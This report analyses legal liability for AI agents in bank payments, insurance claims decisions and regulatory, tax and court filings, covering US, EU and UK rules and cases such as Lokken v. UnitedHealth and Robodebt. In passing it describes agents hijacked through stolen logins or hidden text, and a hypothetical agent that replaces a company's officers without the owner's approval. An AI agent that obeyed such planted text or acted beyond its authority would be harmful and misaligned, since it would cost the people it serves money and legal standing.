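The banks also have a commercial interest. Colliander points out that agents moving savings to whichever bank pays the highest rate could make deposits more expensive for banks. Several banks are building agents themselves, and Citi's new terms don't apply to its own.

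PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, argues that AI developers should share the responsibility when transactions go wrong. The Korea Daily reports his view that technology companies are too casual with people's money and can't treat payments as something to break first and fix later. Developers are better placed than banks to stop agents from misreading fares or obeying hidden text. But his proposal would also spare his own bank some losses, and it could leave customers with a harder case to prove. The EFTA requires a bank to show that a payment was authorised, whereas a customer with a claim against a developer would usually have to prove breach of contract or negligence herself. Regulation E does cover some companies that issue their own card or code for an account at a bank with which they have no agreement, but it probably doesn't cover a developer whose agent uses the customer's login.

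Robinhood, the brokerage and payments company, limits the loss but leaves the customer to bear it. Its agentic accounts, launched in May 2026, keep the agent's money separate and let customers set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with a button. The customer accepts "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to Pape. Regulation E generally excludes transfers made mainly to buy or sell regulated securities, so for stock trades the separate account and the limits may protect the customer more than the EFTA does.

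### How far a bank can shift the burden by contract

The EFTA bans agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. Benton explains that Regulation E also stops a bank from using an agreement to impose more liability for unauthorised transfers than the rules allow. By their own wording, the Wells Fargo and JPMorgan terms apply only as far as the law permits.

In the ticket example, these limits matter most when a thief steals the login. A clause that makes the customer pay $3,000 because her agent's provider leaked her password conflicts with the $50 and $500 caps, and a court should refuse to enforce it. Citi's terms, as reported, seem to impose this liability. In the delegated case, the terms may make little difference, because the law probably puts the loss on the customer anyway.

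The law leaves open whether a payment made by a hijacked agent is authorised, and the banks are trying to settle the question by contract. If a contract term were enough to make a payment authorised, a bank could treat every payment as authorised, and the liability caps would have no effect. Courts therefore have good reason to ask who actually had authority, regardless of the contract terms.

Wells Fargo's revocation rule requires a customer to withdraw the agent's authority in time, keep evidence that she did so and produce it on request. She remains responsible until the bank hears from her. That responsibility is similar to the rule in Regulation E, under which a person with her access device can bind her until she notifies the bank. The evidence requirement goes further than the regulation. Under Regulation E, notice takes effect once a consumer has done what is reasonably necessary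 to inform the bank, even if no particular employee receives the message. A phone call is enough, so a customer who called the bank but kept no screenshot of the agent's settings should still have given valid notice.

Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked American Banker what happens if a customer does everything right and the agent keeps making payments anyway. Regulation E seems to settle this for personal accounts. Once the bank has notice, the exception no longer covers further payments by that agent, and the bank can't rely on the customer's earlier permission.

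Even if the customer hasn't called, Regulation E also treats a bank as notified once it knows of circumstances that would lead to a reasonable belief that an unauthorised transfer has happened or may happen. This is called constructive notice. The banks in Mills's report that saw agents acting independently of their users may have had such notice for those users' accounts. Customers therefore have a reason to ask for the bank's monitoring records as well as the agent's log.

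California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift AI agents' losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), published on 8 December. A day earlier, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported wider regulatory interest in the same question. Lawyers also expect lawsuits, according to Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom*. A ruling on a hijacked agent would be especially useful because the existing rules give the least guidance on such cases.

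### Business accounts

Companies get much less protection than consumers. The EFTA covers only consumers, so a business that disputes a bank transfer must generally rely on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every American state has adopted. The test under Article 4A is whether the bank and the customer agreed on a security procedure, such as a password combined with a code from a separate device, and whether the bank followed it.

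The burden of proof then shifts in stages. The bank can charge the company for a payment the company didn't authorise if the bank shows that the agreed procedure was commercially reasonable and that it accepted the payment in good faith and in line with the procedure and the company's instructions. The company can avoid the loss by proving that the payment was caused neither by anyone it had entrusted with payments nor by anyone who got into its systems or obtained the security details from a source it controlled. It makes no difference whether the company was at fault.

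This works poorly for a company whose agent has been hijacked, because the attacker worked through the company's systems and the company will struggle to prove that the breach came from somewhere else. Faisal notes that Wells Fargo's agreement expressly excludes business accounts from Regulation E's liability rules.

Judges, not juries, decide whether a security procedure was commercially reasonable. They look at the customer's wishes, the size and frequency of its usual payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks and customers use. Two appeals courts reached different results. In *Patco v. People's United Bank* (2012), thieves used a construction company's login to take more than $500,000 in a series of payments. The bank's software had flagged the payments as unusually risky, but no one acted on the warnings, and the court found the procedure unreasonable. In *Choice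 Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), the bank had offered a system that required two people to approve each payment. The customer declined it and had to bear a $440,000 loss.

A company that lets one agent both enter and approve payments takes a risk similar to the one Choice Escrow took. An ordinary two-signature rule may not help. The May version of Wells Fargo's agreement, for example, waives any such requirement for electronic transfers, so a single authorised representative can make them.

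The parts distributor whose agent paid $48,200 to a thief would probably recover nothing from its bank. The agent used valid credentials that the distributor had given it for paying suppliers, and the payment was within its limit. Article 4A also generally lets the receiving bank rely on the account number if it doesn't know that the name belongs to someone else. The distributor could have a stronger case if the bank had ignored the distributor's written instruction to hold the first payment to any changed account.

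Article 4A gives companies some protection against one-sided terms by limiting how far a contract can change its rules on unauthorised payments. A clause that deems every agent's payment authorised may therefore not be enough to protect the bank if its security procedure was unreasonable.

### The European and British rule

European law is more explicit about what a bank's records prove. Under Article 72 of the EU's second Payment Services Directive, when a customer denies having authorised a payment, the provider must prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and unaffected by a technical fault. But a record that a card, app or other payment instrument was used is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment, acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent. The United Kingdom has kept the same rule in regulation 75 of its Payment Services Regulations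 2017. Larger businesses can agree to waive the rule.

In the United States, by contrast, the March version of JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) presumes that the bank's records of a customer's instructions are accurate and makes them binding unless there is an obvious error. Even if a court enforced this term, it wouldn't decide much in the ticket example. The bank did receive an instruction to pay $3,000, but the dispute is over whether the customer allowed it, which the record can't show.

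The European rule therefore suits disputes about agents rather well. Someone in London whose agent spends £3,000 on a £300 ticket can accept that the bank's record is fully accurate and still deny that she consented. The rule also has no direct equivalent of the American exception for people who were given an access device. But the bank may argue that she consented by setting up the agent with her login, since consent can cover a series of payments and takes whatever form she and the bank agreed on. It may also argue that sharing the login was gross negligence, which would make her liable for the whole loss instead of at most £35. The bank has to produce evidence of gross negligence.

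*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the British law firm Pinsent Masons, explains that a user who gives an agent £100 a month to spend hasn't consented to any particular purchase, so it is unclear which purchases are unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators might consider separately whether the user gave the agent authority within certain limits and whether each payment stayed within them. The company that deploys the agent might have to take some responsibility for the second.

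This test would give a different answer in the delegated case, where American law probably makes the customer bear the full $3,000 loss. Her £300 limit would count against the bank or the deployer if she could prove she had set it, and a signed mandate could provide that proof. The mandate would be less useful if a hijacked agent made ten payments to a thief, each below the limit, because each would appear to be within her authority. The firm expects that Britain's reimbursement scheme for victims of payment scams will need to be extended to cover such attacks, and that the developer might have to pay if the weakness was in its software.

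## Approving and denying claims

An insurer has different duties when it approves a claim than when it denies one. If it denies a claim, it must give the claimant reasons, and in American health insurance a qualified person must often make the decision. If it pays a claim it shouldn't have, it must answer to the people whose money it spent: its owners, the reinsurers that cover part of its losses and, in a public programme, taxpayers.

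Suppose a homeowner claims $4,000 for water damage, and the insurer's AI agent concludes from the photographs that the pipe had leaked for months, which the policy excludes. California's claims regulations require the insurer to deny the claim in writing and give every ground for the denial, the facts behind each ground and the policy clause it relies on. If the homeowner sues, she generally has to prove that the policy covers this kind of loss, and the insurer has to prove that the exclusion applies. If the agent pays for the slow leak instead, nobody receives written reasons, and the only account of the decision is in the claim file.

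### The claim file

California requires insurers to keep a file on each claim, whether they approve or deny it. Under section 2695.3 of the California Code of Regulations, *File and Record Documentation*, the file must contain all documents, notes and work papers that reasonably pertain to the claim. It must be detailed enough for an examiner to reconstruct the events, their dates and the insurer's actions. The insurer must also record when it received, processed and sent each material document. It must keep files for the current year and the previous four, so a file from March 2026 must still be available at the end of 2030.

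The rule dates from 1992 and doesn't mention AI, but it suits agents fairly well. For the water damage claim, the file would need the photographs, the policy wording in force that day, and the agent's tool calls with their times. It is less clear whether the file also needs the agent's intermediate text. An adjuster's notes on the photographs belong in the file, and an agent's written assessment of the same photographs looks much like a work paper, so an insurer that lets its software supplier delete that text after 30 days takes a risk. The regulation excuses missing records if the insurer can satisfy the state's Insurance Commissioner that there was a catastrophe or other unusual circumstance, and a routine deletion schedule is hardly unusual.

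The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, issued a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. In it, the NAIC tells insurers that a decision made with AI must meet the same legal standards as any other. It expects insurers to have a written programme for governing AI, and it warns that examiners may ask for records of testing and for contracts with suppliers. It also suggests that insurers negotiate a right to audit their suppliers, which would help them get logs they don't hold themselves. Most states have adopted the bulletin in some form, according to RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

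### Who may refuse a medical claim

Health insurance has stricter rules, mainly for decisions about medical necessity (whether a patient needs the treatment). California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional can make that judgement, and state regulators can inspect the software. *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (Macasero, 2025) reported that about a quarter of health insurance claims in California were denied the year before the law took effect.

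Similar federal rules apply to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits to older and disabled Americans. Since 2024, a plan has had to base its decision on the patient's own circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial made on medical grounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, says a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but can't end care based on the prediction alone and must reassess the patient first. CMS considered further AI rules for 2026 but postponed them, and RISE Health thinks states saw the delay as a chance to make their own.

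Arizona, Connecticut, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas followed California with new laws in 2025, according to Pluribus News's *New laws curb AI use in health insurance denials*. Arizona's law requires a physician to conduct an "individual review" and use "independent medical judgment", Fox News reported. More laws followed in 2026. The table draws mainly on RISE Health, with details of the Alabama law from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Downcoding means paying a bill at a lower rate by reclassifying the treatment.

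| State and bill | In force from | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland HB 1563 | 1 June 2026 | Quarterly reports of denials to the regulator, which can investigate a sharp rise |
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only licensed professionals deny on medical grounds; yearly reports on denials that involved AI |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | A qualified reviewer makes the final decision; written reasons name the criteria |
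| Indiana HB 1271 | 1 July 2026 | A health professional reviews the medical record before AI-based downcoding |
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | Decisions rest on the patient's history; yearly certificate that the insurer monitors the AI for accuracy |
| Colorado HB26-1139 | 1 January 2027 | A competent professional reviews and approves a denial; the insurer keeps audit logs |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A licensed provider reviews and approves a denial |
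| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | Reviewers use independent medical judgement; insurers publish denial statistics |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person reviews every downcoding decision |

The Colorado General Assembly's act *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) allows AI to assist with "expedited approvals", but bars insurers from issuing a medical-necessity denial based solely on an AI system's output without a professional's review and approval. The insurer must keep documentation, audit logs and governance records showing compliance, and tell the state where it uses AI and who reviews the results. An insurer whose agent drafts denials in Colorado will therefore need evidence of what the clinician did as well as what the agent did.

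In Iowa, the doctor who requested the treatment receives a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, but the patient does not, according to the National Law Review. This is an odd gap, since the patient may want to appeal. The patient does still receive the reasons and criteria for the decision.

These laws mostly cover medical decisions by state-regulated insurers. They don't cover Medicare Advantage or the homeowner with the leaking pipe, who has to rely on the ordinary claims rules.

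### PxDx and the 1.2-second review

Requiring a doctor to decide claims is only useful if the doctor looks at each case. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system at the health insurer Cigna that compared the treatment on each bill with the patient's diagnosis and flagged combinations that Cigna didn't accept. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests, in an average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that denying 50 claims took about ten seconds.

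Cigna disputed the criticism. It said that PxDx sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests and treatments, and that because the review came after treatment, nobody went without care. That answers the accusation that it withheld care, but a patient could still have to pay the bill.

PxDx was a fairly simple matching program, not an AI agent, and the denials went out under doctors' names. The reporters could question the reviews because Cigna's records showed how long the reviews took. A lawsuit over the system is still going on, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

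### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The best-known lawsuit about automated denials concerns nH Predict, a program that compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how much care the patient will need after leaving hospital. The company naviHealth, now part of UnitedHealth Group, uses it to manage nursing-home stays for Medicare Advantage members. Gene Lokken, aged 91, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter, a long-standing critic of health insurers, writes that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter also cites internal naviHealth documents that set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the program's projection.

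The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, threatened to fire employees who departed from it, and knew that patients won over 90% of their appeals. UnitedHealth denies these allegations. In its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it says that about 2,000 care coordinators may approve care, but only physicians, of whom there are about 122, may deny it. It says the coordinators use nH Predict to help plan discharges and decide when to review a case, but the physicians don't rely on it.

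Even if UnitedHealth is right about who signs the denials, the program could still affect the denials. A prediction of 17 days may lead a coordinator to schedule a review for day 17, and a patient can't receive a denial until someone reviews her case. A record of the physician's decision alone isn't enough to determine whether that amounts to using the program to decide.

The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, although many people misquote it as an error rate. According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would produce 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 denials were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. UnitedHealth says in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that the appeal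 figure seems to come from the whole Medicare Advantage market.

Market-wide figures have the same limitation but are less extreme. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million of nearly 50 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors won more than 80% of their appeals, but they appealed about 12% of the denials, which left roughly 2.8 million unappealed.

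The court has decided much less than the headlines suggest:

- In February 2025, the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. Two survived, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that goes with a contract. UnitedHealth's policy documents say that clinical staff and physicians make the decisions, and the remaining question is whether the company kept to that.
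- In March 2026, the court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, why the company built it and whether it was meant to supplant doctors. The company must also disclose records from its AI review board, but not the program's source code, data or rules. The judge left open whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.
- The latest ruling in the court's published record, from 1 September 2026, is procedural. According to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026), the judge allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. The *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) had asked to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator.

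As of September, the court had not certified a class or found that an algorithm denied anyone's care. The contract claim survived because UnitedHealth had promised in writing that humans would make the decisions. An insurer that makes the same promise and then deploys an agent will need records to show that it kept the promise, possibly years later. The March order covers the period from January 2017, before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after.

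### The European test

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations, including insurers, from making a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. The organisation must be able to demonstrate that it complied.

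The Court of Justice of the European Union, in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, limited an argument that many insurers would make, that their agent only recommends and a person decides. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it, since otherwise neither company might owe the woman an explanation.

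If a supplier's agent marks claims as fraudulent and the insurer's handlers follow 98% of its findings, the agent's finding could be the decision under the reasoning in SCHUFA, even if a handler's name is on each letter. The test in Colorado's law is whether a qualified person reviewed and approved the denial, which an insurer can try to show one file at a time. Under the European test, the insurer may need figures on how often handlers disagree with the software.

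In its Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment of February 2025, the court explained what a person can ask to know. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the process had used her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, but telling her how different data would have changed the outcome could be enough. If the company claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides what she may see.

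A useful answer for the homeowner might be that the agent would have approved the claim if the photographs had shown no old staining. To establish this, the insurer has to run the claim again with that fact changed, not just ask the agent afterwards. The rerun requires the original data and the same version of the system.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made people disprove debts that a computer had calculated. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients reported every fortnight with tax records, which gave a total for a longer period, often a year. The system spread that total evenly across the fortnights.

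Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in total, and claimed benefits while out of work in the second half. Averaging her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights assigns A$1,000 to each. She correctly reported no earnings for the last 13 fortnights, but the averaged figures make it look as if she hid A$13,000.

The government then wrote asking her to explain the difference. If she didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, sometimes from years before, it could treat the average as her real income and demand repayment. Officials had previously been more likely to get the payslips directly from employers.

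The calculation used simple arithmetic, not AI. The government erred in law by treating an average as proof of what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. In November 2019, it conceded in Deanna Amato's case that such a debt was invalid, and the Federal Court declared it so. When the court approved a class settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

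An AI agent could repeat the mistake, even if it wrote better letters. If it finds a mismatch between two databases and the claimant doesn't answer its letter, it has a reason to investigate but no proof of a debt. A full log of how it found the mismatch wouldn't supply that proof, because the missing evidence is about the claimant's wages.

### Wrong approvals and public money

Overpaid claimants rarely complain, so a wrong approval can stay hidden for years, and the insurer's owners may be the last to learn of it. *Investor suit says UnitedHealth ignored governance, cybersecurity gaps for years* (Hughes, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which shareholders allege that UnitedHealth shut down an internal audit of its Medicare billing. An insurer that stopped checking its AI agent's payments could face a similar allegation, though this one doesn't concern AI agents.

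In many reinsurance contracts, the reinsurer promises to follow the insurer's settlements, so that the two don't argue every claim twice. Under English law, this promise usually binds the reinsurer only if the insurer acted honestly and took all proper and businesslike steps in settling. An insurer whose agent paid 5,000 storm claims might have to show the reinsurer what the agent checked before it paid.

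If a claim is for federal money, the American False Claims Act may apply. It makes a person liable for knowingly submitting a false claim or causing someone else to submit one. The falsehood has to be material, meaning capable of influencing the payment. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, but not an honest mistake. The penalty is generally three times the government's loss plus a sum for each claim. The government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, has to prove the case on the balance of probabilities.

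If a clinic bills Medicare for visits that never happened and an agent approves the bill, the clinic is the obvious defendant. The company that runs the agent can also become a defendant in two main ways. It may pass the false bill on for reimbursement, and so make a claim of its own. Or it may discover that it has received too much public money and keep it. In both cases, the government needs to show what the company knew, using evidence about the people who work there. If a manager received monthly reports that the agent was approving bills for visits by dead patients and changed nothing, that looks like reckless disregard.

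If the file showed that the signature was missing, and the agent read it and paid the claim, the clinic might argue in its defence that the government knew about the defect. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court said that if the government pays a claim despite actually knowing that it breaks a requirement, this is strong evidence that the requirement wasn't material. The better answer is probably that no official knew about the missing signature, but the point is arguable. An agency can avoid the argument by having its agent send such defects to a person.

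An approval doesn't necessarily entitle the recipient to keep the money. In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a home-care provider asked the insurer that processed its Medicare claims how to treat certain grant money, and followed the insurer's incorrect answer. The Supreme Court held that the government could recover the resulting overpayment. A provider that relied on an AI agent's mistaken approval would probably have to repay the money too.

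### Agents that settle claims alone

Insurers have good reasons to want agents to handle claims. After a storm, a family whose food has spoiled is better off with A$300 today than with a careful decision in three weeks. Human adjusters can also reach different decisions about the same damage. A single corporate loss can produce thousands of pages, and PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work* (2026) describes agents that search such files for fraud and for money the insurer can recover. Visavadia (2026), in *Insurance needs to tap into agentic AI to evolve*, reports the argument that agents would lower costs and serve customers better. Refusing to cover unnecessary treatment also saves public money, and UnitedHealth points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control costs.

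Consistency helps only if the rule is right. An agent that misreads an exclusion applies the misreading to every claim until someone notices, whereas an adjuster's misreading affects only her own cases.

Suppliers are marketing more automation than many claims departments want. CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for injury claims (*Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches*, Claims Journal, 2026). That description does not include a limit on what the agents may pay, the number of claims they have closed alone, or their error rate. *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* (Davis, 2026) found a preference for keeping people in charge of the outcome and reported that AI can't yet stop some fraud. Allianz's food-spoilage system in Australia handles mostly small claims, but it is unclear whether a person approves every payout.

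An audit needs separate error rates for approvals and denials, because the two kinds of mistake harm different parties. Suppose an agent handles 20,000 small claims a year, averaging $300. It approves half and denies half, and gets 3% of each wrong. The 300 wrong approvals cost the insurer $90,000. If a human check costs $25 a claim, checking all 10,000 approvals would cost $250,000, so the insurer can sensibly let the agent approve claims without a human check, as long as fraudsters don't discover what it misses. The 300 wrong denials save the insurer $90,000 that it owed to 300 customers. Wrong approvals will eventually show up in the insurer's accounts, but wrong denials may never do so. The insurer therefore needs people to re-examine a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed.

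## Filing to regulators, tax authorities and courts

A filing is a statement to a public authority, and a named person usually has to vouch for it. If an agent fills in a tax return wrongly, the taxpayer who signs it makes a false statement to the government, which a payment to the wrong account does not necessarily involve. She may commit a crime if she knows the return is false. American law also makes it a crime to lie to a federal agency about something that matters to its work, even in an unsworn document.

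Authorities usually want a person's name on a filing, even when software prepares and sends it, because an AI agent can do nearly all the work but no prosecutor can charge it with perjury. Courts cared about who signed filings long before computers existed. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes an 1841 case in which the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept a brief that a litigant's unlicensed agent had signed. The court saw the licensing law as protection against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

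### One tax return from start to finish

Suppose a self-employed photographer pays a tax preparer whose firm uses an AI agent. Her return goes through six steps:

1. The agent collects her income forms, bank statements and receipts. The law doesn't require a person to do this.
2. The agent fills in the return. Software may do this too, but the paid preparer answers for the positions that the return takes.
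3. The photographer declares, under penalties of perjury, that she has examined the return and that it is true, correct and complete to the best of her knowledge and belief. For an electronic return, she signs a form authorising the preparer to submit it. The preparer signs the return as well. Neither of them can leave this to the agent, though another person may sign for her in a few cases, such as serious illness.
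4. The firm's software sends the return to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). An agent can do this once the preparer has her signed form.
5. The IRS's computers accept or reject the return, usually within a day or two. An agent can watch for the reply.
6. If someone later finds a mistake, the agent can draft an amended return, which the photographer signs under the same declaration.

A taxpayer remains responsible for a filing deadline even if someone else misses it. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), an executor relied on a lawyer who filed an estate's tax return three months late, and the Supreme Court upheld a penalty of about $17,000. The Court accepted that a taxpayer may rely on an expert's advice about the law, but held that nobody needs an expert to know that a return has a due date. An appeals court applied the same rule to electronic filing in *Lee v. United States* (2023), after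 an accountant had failed to submit a client's returns for three years. An AI agent that assumes a return was accepted because it was sent could cause the same kind of penalty, because a rejected return doesn't count as filed. The penalty is generally 5% of the unpaid tax for each month the return is late, up to 25%.

Errors in the first step are harder to catch. Suppose one customer sent an income form for $9,000 to an old mailbox that the agent couldn't open. The return looks complete, so the photographer signs it and underpays her tax by $2,500. She hasn't committed perjury, because she believed the return was right. She still owes the $2,500 with interest, and perhaps a 20% penalty ($500) if the IRS decides she was negligent.

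Taxpayers rarely avoid penalties by blaming their software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court upheld penalties against a man who blamed his tax program, noting that such a program is only as good as the information its user enters. That reasoning applies less well to an agent, which looks for the information itself. The photographer may have a better defence if she gave the preparer everything she had and reasonably relied on him. To prove it, she would need a record of which documents and accounts she handed over.

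### Five filings compared

The table compares her return with four other filings. All five are American except the report that an investment firm in the European Union sends to its financial regulator about each trade.

| Filing | Who signs | Standard of care | Deadline | Retention | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal tax return | The taxpayer and any paid preparer | True, correct and complete to the best of the signer's knowledge | Usually 15 April | Three years for the preparer, and usually at least three for the taxpayer | 20% of the underpayment for negligence, 75% for fraud; up to three years in prison for a wilfully false return; for a preparer, at least $1,000 or half the fee, whichever is more |
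| Suspicious-activity report | No named individual; the bank files | The bank must report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect | 30 days after detection, or 60 if there is no suspect | Five years | For wilful breaches, a civil fine of $25,000 or the sum involved up to $100,000, whichever is more, before inflation; up to five years in prison |
| Company's annual report to the SEC | Senior officers and a majority of directors; the chief executive and finance chief also certify it | The certifying officers have reviewed it and know of no material untruth | 60 to 90 days after the year ends, depending on the company | Five years for signature documents | For a false certification, up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if knowing, or $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
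| EU transaction report | Nobody | Complete and accurate | End of the next working day | Five years | Member states must allow fines on firms of at least €5 million or up to 10% of turnover |
| Federal court filing | A lawyer, or a party without one | Reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law | Varies; usually 21 days to answer a lawsuit | None in Rule 11, though local rules may set one | Whatever is enough to deter a repeat, including fines and the other side's costs |

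The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, has the most detailed rules on signatures. Under eCFR's *§ 232.302 Signatures*, part of Regulation S-T, the report carries only typed names. Each signer, including certifying officers, must also sign a separate authentication document, at or before the time of filing, to adopt the typed name as their own. The company must keep that document for five years and produce it if the SEC asks.

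*Electronic Signatures in Regulation S-T Rule 302* (2020) changed an SEC rule that required everyone to sign the authentication document by hand. Officers can now sign it electronically if they first sign a paper by hand accepting that their electronic signature is as binding as a handwritten one. The company must keep that paper for at least seven years after the last electronic signature. The SEC's filing manual, as quoted by the law firm Perkins Coie, defines a signing credential as something "exclusively possessed and controlled by an individual". An officer who lets an AI agent sign with her credential therefore breaks the rule and can more easily deny the signature later.

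The rules are looser about who submits the report. Since September 2025, companies have had to authorise individuals to act for them on EDGAR, the SEC's filing system. Those individuals log in with personal credentials and a second form of identification, according to the SEC's *Keep Filing—Enroll in EDGAR Next Now* (2025). The SEC also lets software connect directly, according to its *EDGAR Next Enrollment Begins Today*. To set this up, a person logs in and creates a digital token that expires after 30 days, according to *Generate API Tokens*, a help page from the software vendor insightsoftware. An agent could presumably submit reports for a month after one login. Since the token shows only that someone renewed the software's access, the authentication document is the only evidence that an officer adopted a particular report.

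eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* makes the bank responsible for reporting suspicious transactions of at least $5,000. No individual has to sign a suspicious-activity report, but individuals can still be penalized for failures. Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed in 2017 to pay $250,000 and stay out of similar jobs for three years after the Treasury Department accused him of failures that included unfiled reports.

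Agents make it harder to tell when the filing deadline starts to run. The bank has 30 days from its "initial detection" of suspicious facts. Regulators have long advised that a computer alert alone doesn't start the 30 days, and that a bank has time to review the alert first. But an agent may do much of that review. If it gathers the account history, compares it with the customer's business and concludes that the payments look like money laundering, the bank arguably has reason to suspect from that moment. If an analyst first opens the agent's conclusion six weeks later, the bank may already have missed the deadline, and the agent's log would show the delay.

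The secrecy rule also covers the log if it reveals that a report exists. A bank may disclose the underlying transactions and documents, so it should store those separately from the agent's drafts. An agent that writes these reports should not also answer customers' messages, since one careless sentence could reveal a report to a customer.

The EU transaction report needs no signature and already lets firms enter an algorithm instead of a person in two of its 65 fields. The first field identifies who or what made the investment decision within the firm, and the second identifies who or what was responsible for carrying out the trade. The firm must use a consistent code for each algorithm. An AI agent that picks trades could fit the first field fairly well.

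Naming an algorithm in a report doesn't relieve the firm of responsibility for it. A firm can pass on some of that responsibility only by sending its reports through a trading venue or an approved reporting mechanism, which is a company authorised to do this work. The venue or mechanism is then responsible for its own failures, but the firm must still take reasonable steps to check the reports. An ordinary AI provider has no such authorisation. Mistakes can also affect a large number of reports. In 2019, under an earlier version of these rules, Britain's regulator fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for failures involving 220 million reports over nearly ten years, or about 16 pence per report.

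### State business registries

American companies file their formation papers, periodic reports and notices of other changes with a state office, usually the secretary of state. These offices mostly check that a form is complete and comes with the right fee, not that its contents are true. The Model Business Corporation Act, on which many states base their company law, describes the duty to accept a proper form as ministerial, meaning the office has little discretion to refuse it.

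AI agents can now pull data from a company's past filings, complete the next form and send it. Suppose an AI agent replaces a company's officers and its registered agent, the person or firm that receives its legal papers, without the owner's approval. If someone sues the company, the papers may go to a stranger, and the company could lose by default before the owner hears of the case.

Correcting the record may not undo the harm. Under the model act, a correction generally takes effect from the date of the original filing, but not against people who relied on the wrong entry and would be harmed by the correction. A bank that made a loan on a false officer's signature might be in that position.

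A company that sells electronic-signature software has urged states to require a tamper-evident log for high-risk filings, showing what the agent received, what it filed and where a person stepped in. Under its proposal, the human filer would stay liable for the contents, and AI companies wouldn't have to reveal how their models work. This limit on the log is sensible because a court trying to undo a false filing mainly needs to know what changed and who approved it. However, the company would benefit from this rule, and it supports its warning with an imagined case like the one above, not a count of real ones.

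A registry could also email the address already on file before it accepts a change of officers. The email would alert the owner whether a thief or an agent had filed the change, but it wouldn't help if her agent also reads and answers the company's email.

### Invented citations in court

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer, or a party without one, to sign every paper filed in a civil case. The signature certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, the signer believes that the legal arguments have a proper basis and that the factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. An electronic filing counts as signed if it has the person's name on it and is submitted through her account with her authorisation. An agent can therefore submit a lawyer's filing for her. If it files something she never authorised, she can argue that she didn't sign it, but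 she'll have to explain why the agent had her login.

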